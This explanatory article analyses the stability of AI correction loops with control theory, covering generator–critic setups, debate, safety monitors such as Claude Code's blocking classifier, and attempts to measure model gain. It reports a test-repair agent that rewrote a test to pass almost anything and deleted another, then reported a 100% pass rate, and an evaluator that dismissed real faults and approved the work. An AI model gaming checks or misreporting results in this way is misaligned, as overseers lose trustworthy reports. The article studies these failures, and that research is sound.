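# Stability of AI systems in which one model critiques or corrects another

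## What is a correction loop, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

In a correction loop, an AI model called the generator produces an output, a critic judges it, and the generator revises it in response. The cycle then repeats. The generator is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to write more of it. The critic can be another language model, the same model with different instructions, or an ordinary program such as a word counter or a suite of software tests. Developers build these loops hoping that the generator can fix a faulty draft once the critic points out the fault.

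In the textbook definition of feedback, as in *Experimental continuation in nonlinear dynamics* (2024), a controller senses a system's output and uses it to adapt the system's input. A system with feedback is called closed-loop, and one without it is called open-loop. In 1948, Norbert Wiener made such systems a general subject of study, under the name cybernetics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that starts from Wiener's work, warns that negative feedback, which pushes against an error, is not the same as stability. For example, a driver who turns the wheel too sharply every time the car drifts is correcting in the right direction but may still run off the road.

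Control theory has two classic tests for whether a loop stays within bounds, the small-gain theorem and the passivity theorem. Applying either one requires knowing what each part of the loop sends and which part receives it.

### Who sends what to whom

In **self-refinement**, a single model writes a draft, criticises it when prompted, and then uses both the draft and the criticism to write a new version. Aman Madaan and colleagues published the standard example, Self-Refine, in 2023. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, points out that no part of this loop has independent access to the truth. Some versions leave out the written criticism. For example, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve the abstract of a scientific paper, then gave it the result and asked again, for ten rounds.

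In a loop with a **generator and a separate critic**, the generator sends a draft to the critic, which sends back a critique. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a loop for designing web pages in which one agent built the page and a second opened it in a browser, clicked around, scored it on four criteria and wrote a critique for the next attempt. Runs went through 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. The engineer separated the two roles because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it. Separation alone did not fix this. In early runs of a later version, built for writing software, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. The critic can also be a plain program. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one that counted words, checked for required phrases and reported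 every remaining violation exactly.

In **peer debate**, several models answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over repeated rounds, with no fixed critic. Itkin models this as agents that shift their beliefs toward those of their neighbours. In this model, a correct agent moves toward its mistaken neighbours as readily as they move toward it, so something else has to pull the group toward the truth. Itkin adds "correctors", agents with access to verified evidence, to do this.

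In **judged debate**, two models argue opposite sides and a judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The debaters answer each other's arguments, which forms a loop during the debate. The verdict comes after the debate, so it creates a second, slower loop only if developers use it to train the debaters.

A **monitor** is a model that watches another model's output. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a classifier as a monitor to check risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path. The agent then tries something else, which the classifier also checks. This is a loop because the refusal becomes an input to the agent's next step.

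The monitor that OpenAI runs on its internal coding agents sends nothing back to the agent during a session, so it does not form a correction loop in that time. SecurityBrief reported that it covered tens of millions of working sessions in five months, checking actions after they had happened and sending alerts to human reviewers. The agent behaves as it would with the monitor switched off, so the monitor can neither stabilize nor destabilize it, however accurate the alerts are. If staff later retrain the model because of the alerts, they do close a loop, but each cycle takes weeks or months. The same grader can be used with or without a loop, depending on whether its verdict goes back to the agent. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers model-based graders that score finished outputs in batches, and also a grader that sends an agent back to revise its work until it passes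 or reaches a limit on rounds.

By late 2026 these loops are ordinary product features. In August, Anthropic made the blocking classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. The code editor Cursor has a similar classifier that sends the agent an explanation of each block. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a service in which a separate grader checks an agent's work against a written rubric and returns a list of failures. In Microsoft's Researcher agent, GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it. This is a single correction so far, but Microsoft expects the exchange to run in both directions eventually, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*. Structural engineers have also tried the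 idea. The system in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) gives the model a list of building code violations, with the actual value, the limit and the excess for each, and asks it to fix them.

### State, error and fixed point

The state of a loop is everything its next round depends on. For a language model, this includes the conversation so far as well as the current draft, because both are part of the model's input. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state as its full context window (all the text in the model's input) plus any lasting memory.

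An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this. They took runs in which a model had started repeating an earlier draft, kept the draft and the feedback, and deleted the rest of the dialogue. For two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, the chance of breaking out of the repetition on the next step rose by 42 and 49 percentage points. With other models and tasks, the deletion sometimes made escape less likely, in one case by 61 points. In both cases, the same draft and feedback led to different next steps, so the loop's state included more than the draft.

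The error, e, is the distance between the current output and the correct one. If a draft should be 200 words long but runs to 210, e is 10. For a factual claim, Itkin represents each agent's belief as a number and subtracts the true value. There is no agreed way to measure this distance for an essay, so in that case the arithmetic below is only illustrative.

However, a loop acts on the critic's estimate of e rather than on e itself. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) describe self-correction in terms borrowed from control engineering and call their critic a sensor. It estimates how bad an answer is from how well five sampled solutions agree, the model's stated confidence in each step, and whether each step seems to follow from the one before, but a wrong answer can do well on all three.

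A fixed point is a state that the loop maps to itself, such as a text that the model returns unchanged. Further rounds under the same conditions will not alter it. Models tend to keep making small edits, such as changing commas, so Wu, Xu and colleagues also count approximate fixed points, where two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text by edit distance and less than 3% of its word count.

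### One equation, three behaviours

Suppose the critic reports the error correctly and each revision removes a fraction k of it. Call k the correction strength. What remains after one round is

e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t)

where t counts the rounds. After t rounds the error is (1 − k) multiplied by itself t times, times the starting error. Starting from e = 10, three values of k give three quite different histories:

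| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −17.28 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 20.74 |

Suppose a draft is 10 words too long, and the model changes its length by k times the error the critic reports. With k = 0.5, the model cuts 5 words, then half of the remaining excess, and so on, so the error converges steadily toward zero. With k = 1.5, it cuts 15 words and ends up 5 short, then adds 7.5 and ends up 2.5 over. The error oscillates, with its sign flipping each round, but it shrinks at the same rate as with k = 0.5. With k = 2.2, the model cuts 22 words, and every later repair overshoots by more than the one before it. This amplification makes the output worse each round, even though the critic's reports are accurate.

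The error converges to zero from any starting point when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, or equivalently when k is between 0 and 2. This convergence is what Itkin means by stability. At k = 2, the error alternates between 10 and −10 forever, so it stays bounded but never settles. Boundedness is the weaker property that the two theorems address. At k = 0, the error never changes, so every state is a fixed point, good or bad. If k is negative, each revision goes in the wrong direction and the error grows without changing sign.

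A loop can oscillate and still be stable, like the one in the middle column of the table, which converges. A stronger correction is not always better, because k = 1 would reach the target in a single round and any larger value overshoots.

### Stopping, settling and being right

People who say that a correction loop "converged" may mean that it stopped, that it is stable, or that it reached the right answer. A loop can have one of these properties without the others.

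Stopping is the easiest property to guarantee, because the software around the models can count rounds. CyberCorrect allows three rounds, Jiang and colleagues allowed eight, and the software-testing agent studied in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) ran for as many as sixteen. A cap guarantees only that the loop ends. If the k = 2.2 loop is stopped after three rounds, its error is −17.28, which is larger in magnitude than the error it started with.

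More sophisticated stopping rules can still accept a bad answer. Wu, Liu and Shu also end the loop when the estimated severity of the error, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by less than 0.05 between rounds. This rule only checks whether the estimate has stopped changing, so an answer that the detector rates at 0.9 twice in a row is returned and labelled as converged.

A loop can be stable and still settle on the wrong answer, because stability depends on how the loop responds to an error, while correctness depends on where its fixed point lies. Suppose the critic's target is slightly off, so that it reports no error when the true error e is 3. Each round then removes a fraction k of e − 3. With k = 0.5, the true error runs 10, 6.5, 4.75, 3.875 and approaches 3. The range of stable k is the same as before, and no choice of k will bring the error to zero. A steady outside push has a milder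 effect. If something adds 1 to the error in every round, as the faulty agents do in Itkin's model, the k = 0.5 loop settles at 1/k = 2, and a stronger correction reduces this error, up to a point. In both cases the loop is stable by the strict definition if we measure from its resting point instead of from the truth. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same separation in model training, where a persistent bias can shift the point at which learning settles away from the real objective.

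Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest example with actual language models. Their program gave each model an exact list of the remaining errors in its draft, such as the number of excess words or a missing phrase, and the model had eight revisions to fix them. Many runs failed. Among the failures on exact length, 55% ended with three identical drafts in a row. The figure was 49% for rules about where particular words must appear, and 71% for rules that combined sentence counts with forbidden words or length limits. These loops had settled on text that still broke the rules. Three identical drafts show that a loop came to rest, but not that it would return to the same draft after a disturbance, and eight rounds is a short time to watch. The feedback was correct throughout, so the failure was in the models' response to it.

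Lee's testing agent had to repair failing software tests, and its only feedback was whether they passed. One test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth repair, the agent rewrote the test to accept nearly any value, so the test passed. In another suite, the agent deleted the test it could not fix, and the final report gave a 100% pass rate. The reported error was zero, so nothing inside the loop could have distinguished this outcome from success.

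How much one can infer from a loop having settled seems to depend heavily on how the loop was built. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gives an example from outside critic loops, a network that solves Sudoku by feeding its own output back through itself. A parameter sets how strongly the original puzzle enters each pass. At 0.1 the process does not converge. At the trained setting of 0.47 it reaches an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. Above 0.7 it converges within a few steps, from any start, to a single fixed point that no longer solves the puzzle. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two training methods for similar networks, also on Sudoku. With one method, whether the output had stopped changing predicted a correct solution no better than chance, while with the other it predicted correctness almost perfectly.

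## What do the small-gain and passivity theorems guarantee?

The equation e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t) can predict a loop's behavior if k is known. Nobody knows k for a language model, and it probably changes from round to round. The small-gain and passivity theorems require only a rough limit on what the parts of a loop can do to a signal. Each theorem's guarantee covers any parts that stay within its limit, however complicated they are inside.

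Zames (1966) gave both results in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. Engineers could already test the stability of linear loops whose parts never change, based roughly on how much the loop amplified a signal and how long it delayed it. Zames found that the same two properties often determine stability in loops with nonlinear or changing parts. The small-gain theorem uses only amplification. The passivity theorem depends on whether a part's output acts in the same direction as its input or against it, and a delay can reverse that direction.

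### Signal size and gain

A signal here is a list of numbers with one entry per round, such as the number of excess words in each successive draft. Two common measures of its size are the peak, which is the largest entry ignoring signs, and the energy size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the errors 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, the peak is 10 and the energy size is about 11.5. For an error that stays at 3 forever, the peak is 3 but the energy size is infinite. A finite peak therefore means only that the error stays within bounds, while a finite energy size means that it also shrinks toward zero.

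The gain g of a part is the smallest number for which

size of output ≤ g × size of input

holds for every possible input. A critic that overstates every error by 10% has a gain of 1.1. Because the definition covers the worst case, a model that shrinks almost every signal but triples one rare kind has a gain of at least 3.

Few components of an AI system have a provable gain. One is softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) prove in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* that when the scores change by some distance, the probabilities move at most half as far.

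### The small-gain theorem

Suppose the generator has gain g₁ and the critic has gain g₂. Let a be the signal that reaches the generator and b the signal that reaches the critic. Something outside the loop, say a stray instruction from a user, adds a disturbance d to the generator's input. Writing ‖a‖ for the size of a,

‖a‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + g₂‖b‖

‖b‖ ≤ g₁‖a‖

The first line holds because a is the sum of the disturbance and the critic's output, and a sum is never larger than the sizes of its terms added together. Substituting the second line into the first gives

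‖a‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + g₁g₂‖a‖

and, if the loop gain g₁g₂ is below one,

‖a‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − g₁g₂)

The argument so far covers one disturbance. If a second enters at the critic's input, the same substitution works with one more term.

The last step subtracts g₁g₂‖a‖ from both sides, which is valid only if ‖a‖ is finite, and that is what the proof is supposed to establish. The standard remedy is to cut every signal off at some round T. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) builds this step into its definition of stability. Each truncated signal is a list of finitely many numbers, so its size is finite and the bound holds up to round T. Because the bound doesn't depend on T, it also holds for the full signals.

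The loop's equations must also have a solution. Teel and colleagues point out that if both parts pass their inputs on unchanged and instantly, the equations have no solution unless the disturbances cancel exactly. The discrete-time version in *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021) therefore assumes that every set of disturbances leads to exactly one set of signals. A loop that runs in rounds meets this condition automatically, because the draft already exists when the critic reads it.

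If a generator has gain 0.8 and its critic has gain 1.1, the critic amplifies, but the loop gain is only 0.88. A disturbance can therefore grow at most 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3 times, at the point where it enters. This bound adds 1 for the disturbance itself, 0.88 for its first trip around the loop, 0.77 for its second, and so on. If a disturbance of 1 arrives in every round and each trip returns it with the same sign, the signal reaches about 6 after ten rounds and approaches 8.3. If each trip flips the sign, the signal instead settles at 1/1.88, or about 0.53. The theorem gives the same bound for both loops because gain ignores signs.

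The bound gets weaker as the loop gain approaches one. A disturbance could grow up to 20 times at a gain of 0.95 and up to 100 times at 0.99. Both loops are stable, but the second could probably amplify disturbances too much for most people to rely on it.

A biased critic needs separate treatment because a system with finite gain must output zero when its input is zero. The critic that reported no error when the draft was off by 3 would report −3 for a perfect draft. The usual solution is to treat the bias as another disturbance. The bound then includes the effect of the bias, but the theorem does not remove that effect.

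Zames also proved versions of these results for differences between signals. If g limits how far apart two inputs can end up, two runs of the loop converge when the loop gain is below one. If the whole state also passes through the loop once per round, each round is a contraction, so the loop has exactly one fixed point, which every starting draft approaches.

These theorems assume a way of measuring distance, which essays lack. *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* (2025) contains a small-gain theorem that replaces distances with more general notions of nearness and boundedness. That helps in principle, but someone would still have to define which essays are near each other and then show that the models meet the theorem's conditions under that definition.

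### Disturbances that never stop

Eduardo Sontag's notion of input-to-state stability covers disturbances that arrive in every round. Sontag describes two things one wants from a stable system: small inputs should eventually leave only small outputs, and the overshoot along the way should be small too. For the one-equation loop with an added push d(t) that never exceeds D in size,

|e(t)| ≤ |1 − k|ᵗ |e(0)| + D / (1 − |1 − k|)

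The first term is the memory of the starting error, which fades if the loop is stable. The second is the residual error that the pushes can sustain forever. How much of it actually appears depends on their timing:

| k | Error left by a constant push of 1 | Error left by the worst push of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 10 |

Above k = 1 the loop overshoots every round, so the worst push is one that changes sign every round in step with it. A developer who tested the loop only against a steady bias would see it improve as k rose to 1.9, even though its response to an alternating push becomes five times as large between 1.5 and 1.9.

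The gain can also vary with the size of the error. A model might respond proportionately more to large errors than to small ones, so the limit on its output is a curve γ(s) rather than a straight line g × s. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved a theorem for this case. It requires that applying one curve to a size s, and then the other curve to the result, gives a value smaller than s by a suitable margin. Teel and colleagues give an example in which one part amplifies exponentially, so no finite g bounds it, while its partner's output levels off at some maximum M. The loop is stable if the scale factor on the exponential part is below 1/(eᴹ − 1), which is about 0.58 for M = 1.

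### More than two parts

In peer debate each model reads several others, so there is no single loop along which to multiply gains. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) instead collects the gains in a matrix, where the entry in row i and column j limits how strongly part j acts on part i. If the spectral radius of this matrix (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below one, the whole network is input-to-state stable. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a list of errors can grow each time the matrix is applied to it.

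For two parts, the spectral radius is the square root of g₁g₂, so the condition is the same as before. With three parts, checking each pair is not enough. Suppose three models each take in the errors of the other two with a gain of 0.55. Each pair alone has a loop gain of about 0.30, well below 1, but the spectral radius of the whole system is 1.1. If all three models make the same error, each receives 0.55 times that error from each of the other two, so the shared error grows by 10% per round. Reducing the gains to 0.45 lowers the spectral radius to 0.9.

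*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* extends the condition to nonlinear gains. According to *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023), if the gains are constants and each member settles exponentially fast on its own, a spectral radius below one makes the network settle exponentially fast too.

### Passivity and stored energy

A critic that pushes toward the target can have the same gain as one that pushes away from it. To tell them apart, we need the product of each critic's input and output, which is positive when both have the same sign.

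A part is passive if there is a storage function V, a quantity that depends on the part's state and is never negative, such that in every round

V(after) − V(before) ≤ input × output

The names come from electricity. If the input is a voltage and the output a current, their product is the power that the component absorbs. The passivity condition, summed over many rounds as in *Adaptive Control* (2024), is that the stored energy never exceeds the initial energy plus the energy supplied, so a passive component can give back only energy it started with or received. This energy need not be a physical quantity, as Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) stress in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, and for drafts and critiques it is not.

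A corrector that multiplies the error by k is passive for every positive k, because its input and output always have the same sign. It needs no storage. A passive part can therefore have a large gain, such as k = 50.

The passivity theorem concerns negative feedback, where the loop subtracts the output of one part from the input of the other. Call the parts the plant and the corrector. The plant receives u = d − z and produces y. The corrector receives y and produces z. The energy supplied to the two of them together is

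uy + yz = (d − z)y + yz = dy

Each part absorbs the energy the other gives out, so the total stored energy can rise only when an outside disturbance adds to it.

This alone does not keep the signals bounded once disturbances arrive. A weight on a frictionless spring shows why. Weight and spring are both passive, but they pass the same energy back and forth forever, and a weak push in the right rhythm drives the swing higher without limit. The theorem therefore requires some strictness, which plays the role of friction. Suppose the corrector absorbs at least εy² more per round than it stores, for some fixed positive ε. If both stores start empty, adding up all rounds gives

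ε‖y‖² ≤ sum of dy ≤ ‖d‖ ‖y‖

and so ‖y‖ ≤ ‖d‖/ε, with sizes measured by energy. In the form Zames gave it, both parts are passive and one of them is strictly so and has finite gain. Teel and colleagues list other combinations that also work, such as both parts having a margin on their outputs. These versions allow disturbances at either point in the loop, which is why they require more than the short derivation above.

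The requirement of strict passivity is hard to avoid when little is known about the other part. *Converse passivity theorems* (2017) proves that if a bounded part whose behaviour does not change over time forms a stable loop with every bounded passive partner, then that part must be strictly passive.

*Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) applies passivity to learning algorithms. The learner's input is the payoffs, and its output is the difference between its current strategy and a fixed alternative. The product of input and output is how much more the learner earns than the alternative would have earned. If the learner is passive for every fixed alternative, its initial stored energy limits the total amount by which any fixed strategy can ever beat it. However, Abdelraouf and Shamma show that in some environments a learner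 without this guarantee earns more on average than one with it.

### A one-round delay is not passive

A part that returns its input one round late is not passive. A critic that judges the previous draft instead of the current one contains such a delay. If the input alternates 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the output is 0, 1, −1, 1 and so on. From the second round on, input times output is always −1, so after T rounds the part has given out T − 1 units of energy. No finite store of energy could supply that amount for every T.

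A delay has a gain of exactly 1, so adding one to a loop leaves the loop gain unchanged and preserves any small-gain guarantee. A passivity guarantee may not survive, and in that case how much delay the loop tolerates depends on k. Sometimes a different choice of output restores passivity. *Delay-dependent passivity and stability of linear port-Hamiltonian systems* (2026) works through a delayed system that is not passive for its natural output but is passive for a specially constructed one.

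### One loop by both methods

A draft keeps whatever the last edit left in it. If e(t) is the number of excess words and u(t) is the change in length that the next edit makes, then

e(t+1) = e(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k e(t)

The first equation describes an accumulator, which adds up all the edits it has received, and the second describes the corrector. Together they give the original loop, e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t).

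The small-gain theorem guarantees nothing when applied to these two parts. If every edit adds one word, the accumulator's input never exceeds 1, but the error grows without bound. The accumulator therefore has infinite gain, and so does the loop for any positive k, even k = 0.5, where the loop is well behaved.

Passivity comes closer. Let the stored energy be V = e²/2. One edit changes it by

(e + u)²/2 − e²/2 = eu + u²/2

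The accumulator is not passive, because the change exceeds the limit of eu by u²/2. In continuous time there is no excess, and Teel and colleagues use the continuous accumulator as a standard example of a passive system. The extra term appears because an edit in rounds arrives all at once, while the product eu uses only the error before the edit. If the output were the average of the errors before and after the edit, e + u/2, the change would equal the product of input and output. That output depends directly on the current input, and *Interconnection of (Q,S,R)-Dissipative Systems in Discrete Time* (2023) identifies such dependence as a necessary condition for passivity in discrete time.

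The corrector can make up the shortfall. It absorbs ke² per round, and the accumulator's excess is u²/2 = k²e²/2. The stored energy therefore changes by

−ke² + k²e²/2 = −k(1 − k/2)e²

which is negative exactly when k is in the stable range, 0 < k < 2. For a draft that starts 10 words too long, V starts at 50. With k = 0.5 it drops to 12.5 after one edit, and with k = 1.5 it also drops to 12.5, though the draft is now too short. With k = 2 it stays at 50, and with k = 2.2 it rises to 72.

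This is a special case of a theorem that *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems* (Cyrus and Lessard, 2021) quotes from an earlier textbook. The theorem uses numbers to measure each part's surplus or shortage of passivity, and the loop is stable if the surplus of one part exceeds the shortage of the other.

A shortage of passivity is harder to offset in a system with more parts. Su, Khong and Su (2025), in *Passivity Compensation*, studied networks of agents in continuous time and found that the agents' surpluses can offset a shortage only if no more than one agent has a shortage. The links between agents can also supply surplus. A group of revising models would seem to need surplus from the links, since every accumulator that works in rounds has a shortage.

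The small-gain theorem also proves stability if we divide the loop differently. Suppose we write the edit as u = −e + v, where −e is a perfect correction and v is the miss. Then e(t+1) = v(t). One part of the loop is now a one-round delay, with gain 1, and the other turns the error e into the miss v = (1 − k)e, with gain |1 − k|. The loop gain is |1 − k|, which is below one exactly when k is between 0 and 2. So a small-gain test may fail only because the loop was divided badly. Control engineers call this kind of redivision "loop shifting", and Cyrus and Lessard note that it connects the classical passivity and small-gain theorems in general.

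### Which edits bring a draft closer?

The edit doesn't have to be proportional to the error for the stored energy to fall. Any edit u changes the stored energy by u(e + u/2), which is negative when **the edit opposes the error and is less than twice its size**. If a draft is 10 words too long, any cut of fewer than 20 words brings it closer to the target. A cut of 19 leaves it 9 words short, and a cut of 21 leaves it 11 words short. Because the size of the edit can vary unpredictably from round to round, this condition is much more plausible for a language model than a constant k, although only measured edits can show whether a given model meets it. The stuck loops in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* fail the condition because the edit is zero.

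The error can shrink in every round without converging to zero. Suppose a model removes half of the error in the first round, a quarter of what remains in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Each edit obeys the rule, but an error of 10 levels off at about 2.9. To guarantee convergence to zero, the edits need a margin that does not shrink. If every edit opposes the error e and has a size between a|e| and (2 − a)|e|, for some fixed a between 0 and 1, each round leaves at most 1 − a times the previous error.

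Most drafts can be wrong in several ways at once, which makes the rule stricter. Suppose a report has two chapters with separate word limits, and the first is 10 words over while the second is exactly right. An edit cuts 10 words from the first and adds 12 to the second. It removes the reported excess completely, and its total size, about 15.6, is less than twice the error, but the distance from the target grows from 10 to 12. With several components, an edit reduces the error only if it is shorter than 2|e| cos θ, where |e| is the size of the error and θ is the angle between the edit and the direct route to the target. At 60 degrees the limit is |e| instead of 2|e|. An edit at a right angle always makes the draft worse, because it changes something else without reducing the original error.

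### When the tests fail, and when passing is not enough

Both theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions for stability, so a loop that fails to meet them may still be stable. Suppose the corrector acts on the previous error, so that e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.25 e(t−1). If the error is 10 in each of the first two rounds, it then falls to 7.5, 5, 3.1 and 1.9, and continues toward zero. Neither theorem applies to this accumulator and corrector, because the accumulator has infinite gain and the delayed corrector is not passive.

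The conditions become necessary when the loop must be stable with every partner that respects a given limit. Cyrus and Lessard review results of this kind for loops in which one part is linear and does not change over time, and the only thing known about its partner is a limit on its gain. If the loop gain is one or more, some permitted partner makes the loop unstable. That partner can be as simple as a constant multiplier followed by a delay. If the partner is known to have no memory, the classical conditions are again only sufficient. For a particular generator and critic, a failed test therefore leaves open whether the loop is stable.

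A loop that meets the conditions of the passivity theorem can still leave errors uncorrected, because the theorem bounds the signals that the parts exchange, and the error can have components that never enter those signals. For example, suppose a draft is 10 words too long and contains 4 false claims, and the critic only counts words. If the stored energy V is half the sum of the two squared errors, it starts at 58. The edits bring the length error to zero, and V falls to 8 and stays there because the false claims remain. The loop still behaves as the theorem requires, since the critic's output has gone to zero.

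The missing condition is detectability, which requires a part's state to go to zero if its input and output both stay at zero. Sivaranjani and colleagues likewise note that, for passive systems in general, negative feedback keeps the stored energy from rising, but convergence to the target also requires strictness or detectability. Without either, LaSalle's invariance principle shows only that, if the motion is bounded, the state approaches the largest set in which it can remain without the energy changing. In the example, that set contains every draft of the right length, true or false.

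A critic can also measure the right quantity but miss small errors. If it reports nothing for errors of up to 3 words, the error in the k = 0.5 loop falls from 10 words to 5 to 2.5 and stays there. The testing agent that deleted the failing test is a more serious case, because the agent itself changed what the critic could detect.

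## Can the gain of a language model be measured?

To apply the small-gain theorem to a real generator, an engineer would need a way to measure how far apart two texts are, and a limit on the model's response that holds for every draft, every conversation and every random choice of words. The passivity theorem requires more structure because it multiplies input by output, which only makes sense if a critique and an edit are quantities of the same kind.

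### The distance between two texts

Researchers usually compare texts through embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, used embeddings to track texts that a model repeatedly rewrote. Raw similarity scores are misleading here because embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts score as similar. Tacheny therefore rescaled the scores to fit human judgements of sentence pairs, and reached a rank correlation of about 0.86 with those judgements.

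Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, which is enough to tell whether successive drafts are getting closer together. But a gain is a ratio, and its value depends on the scale. If a distance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the ratio is 0.5, but if every distance is replaced by its square root, the ratio is 0.71. Embedding distance is also a poor substitute for the error e. "Take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" probably have similar embeddings, though one could be dangerous advice. Tacheny concludes that the conditions of classical stability theorems "cannot be verified" when a prompted model transforms text.

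### A limit that covers every input

A language model represents its input as numbers, so the change in its output can be divided by the change in its input. The largest such ratio is the Lipschitz constant, which is the gain for differences between signals. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the standard form of self-attention, the operation that lets each word in a language model's input draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, lists upper limits on the constant for inputs within a bounded region, but these grow with the size of the input and the length of the text. One contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples that factor.

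Any actual model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so its gain must have some finite limit, but that limit can be very large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models while holding the Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10, a model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a limit of 10²⁶⁴, so a small-gain proof would need a critic with a gain below 10⁻²⁶⁴. In practice, the model's behavior was far less extreme than this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

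Even a limit of 10 would cover only the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The model then has to pick one of those tokens, and a tiny change in the scores can change which one it picks. The rest of the draft may then be different too.

### A response that depends on the conversation

Zames's theorems allow a component to change over time, as long as one bound holds for every form it might take. A language model's response changes a great deal with its instructions. When Tacheny had a model paraphrase a text repeatedly, the versions clustered around one meaning, but they formed no stable cluster when the same model had to negate the text each time. A measured gain therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, conversation history and sampling settings.

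Sampling also means that the same input can produce different outputs. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey the use of language models to control physical systems and note that these models lack the boundedness and Lipschitz continuity that analyses of other learned controllers assume. They instead write the model's output as an ideal value plus an error, and assume that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most some β(ε). If the rest of the loop is input-to-state stable, its state should then usually stay within a range set by the size of those errors. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and consider the lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. Until such proofs exist, they recommend that the language model only adjust goals and settings, slowly, while a conventional controller with proven stability runs the fast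 loop. This recommendation doesn't carry over to a loop that revises essays, because it has no such controller.

### Why a fitted gain is not a bound

Another way to estimate the gain is to give the model many drafts and fit a number to its responses, but this does not provide the upper bound that the small-gain theorem requires. Each trial yields a ratio of output size to input size, and the largest ratio observed is only a lower bound on the true gain. If 1% of drafts cause a threefold overreaction, a test on 100 random drafts will miss all of them 37% of the time. Even if the test includes some of them, averaging the ratios can mask the overreaction.

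Sharf (2020) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain* that a close estimate of the gain takes roughly as many samples as a close approximation of the whole system. An engineer can use a test to bound the response to nearby inputs only if they already know a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose L is 2 and an input of size 10 gives an output of size 8, for a ratio of 0.8. An input of size 9 at a distance of 1 from the first could still give an output of size 10, for a ratio of 1.11. To rule this out, the tests have to be close enough together to cover every possible input. For a language model, nobody knows L, and there are far too many possible drafts to cover.

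Measurements can still refute a proposed limit. They can also show how a loop tends to behave on drafts like the ones tested, which is a more modest but probably more useful goal.

### Nineteen models and an exact critic

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (September 2026) comes closest to measuring the gain directly. It uses exact critics, as described earlier, and its tasks have natural measures of distance, such as the number of excess words.

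Jiang and colleagues used three families of tasks. The exact-length tasks required an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and the inclusion of three to five given words or phrases. The lexical tasks required certain words to appear, to occupy set positions or to end particular sentences. The compositional tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence. Each of the 19 models attempted 480 cases per family, with up to eight revisions per case, for a total of 27,360 runs. The table shows how often a selection of the models finally met every requirement.

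| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 10.4% | 26.3% | 62.9% | 33.2% |
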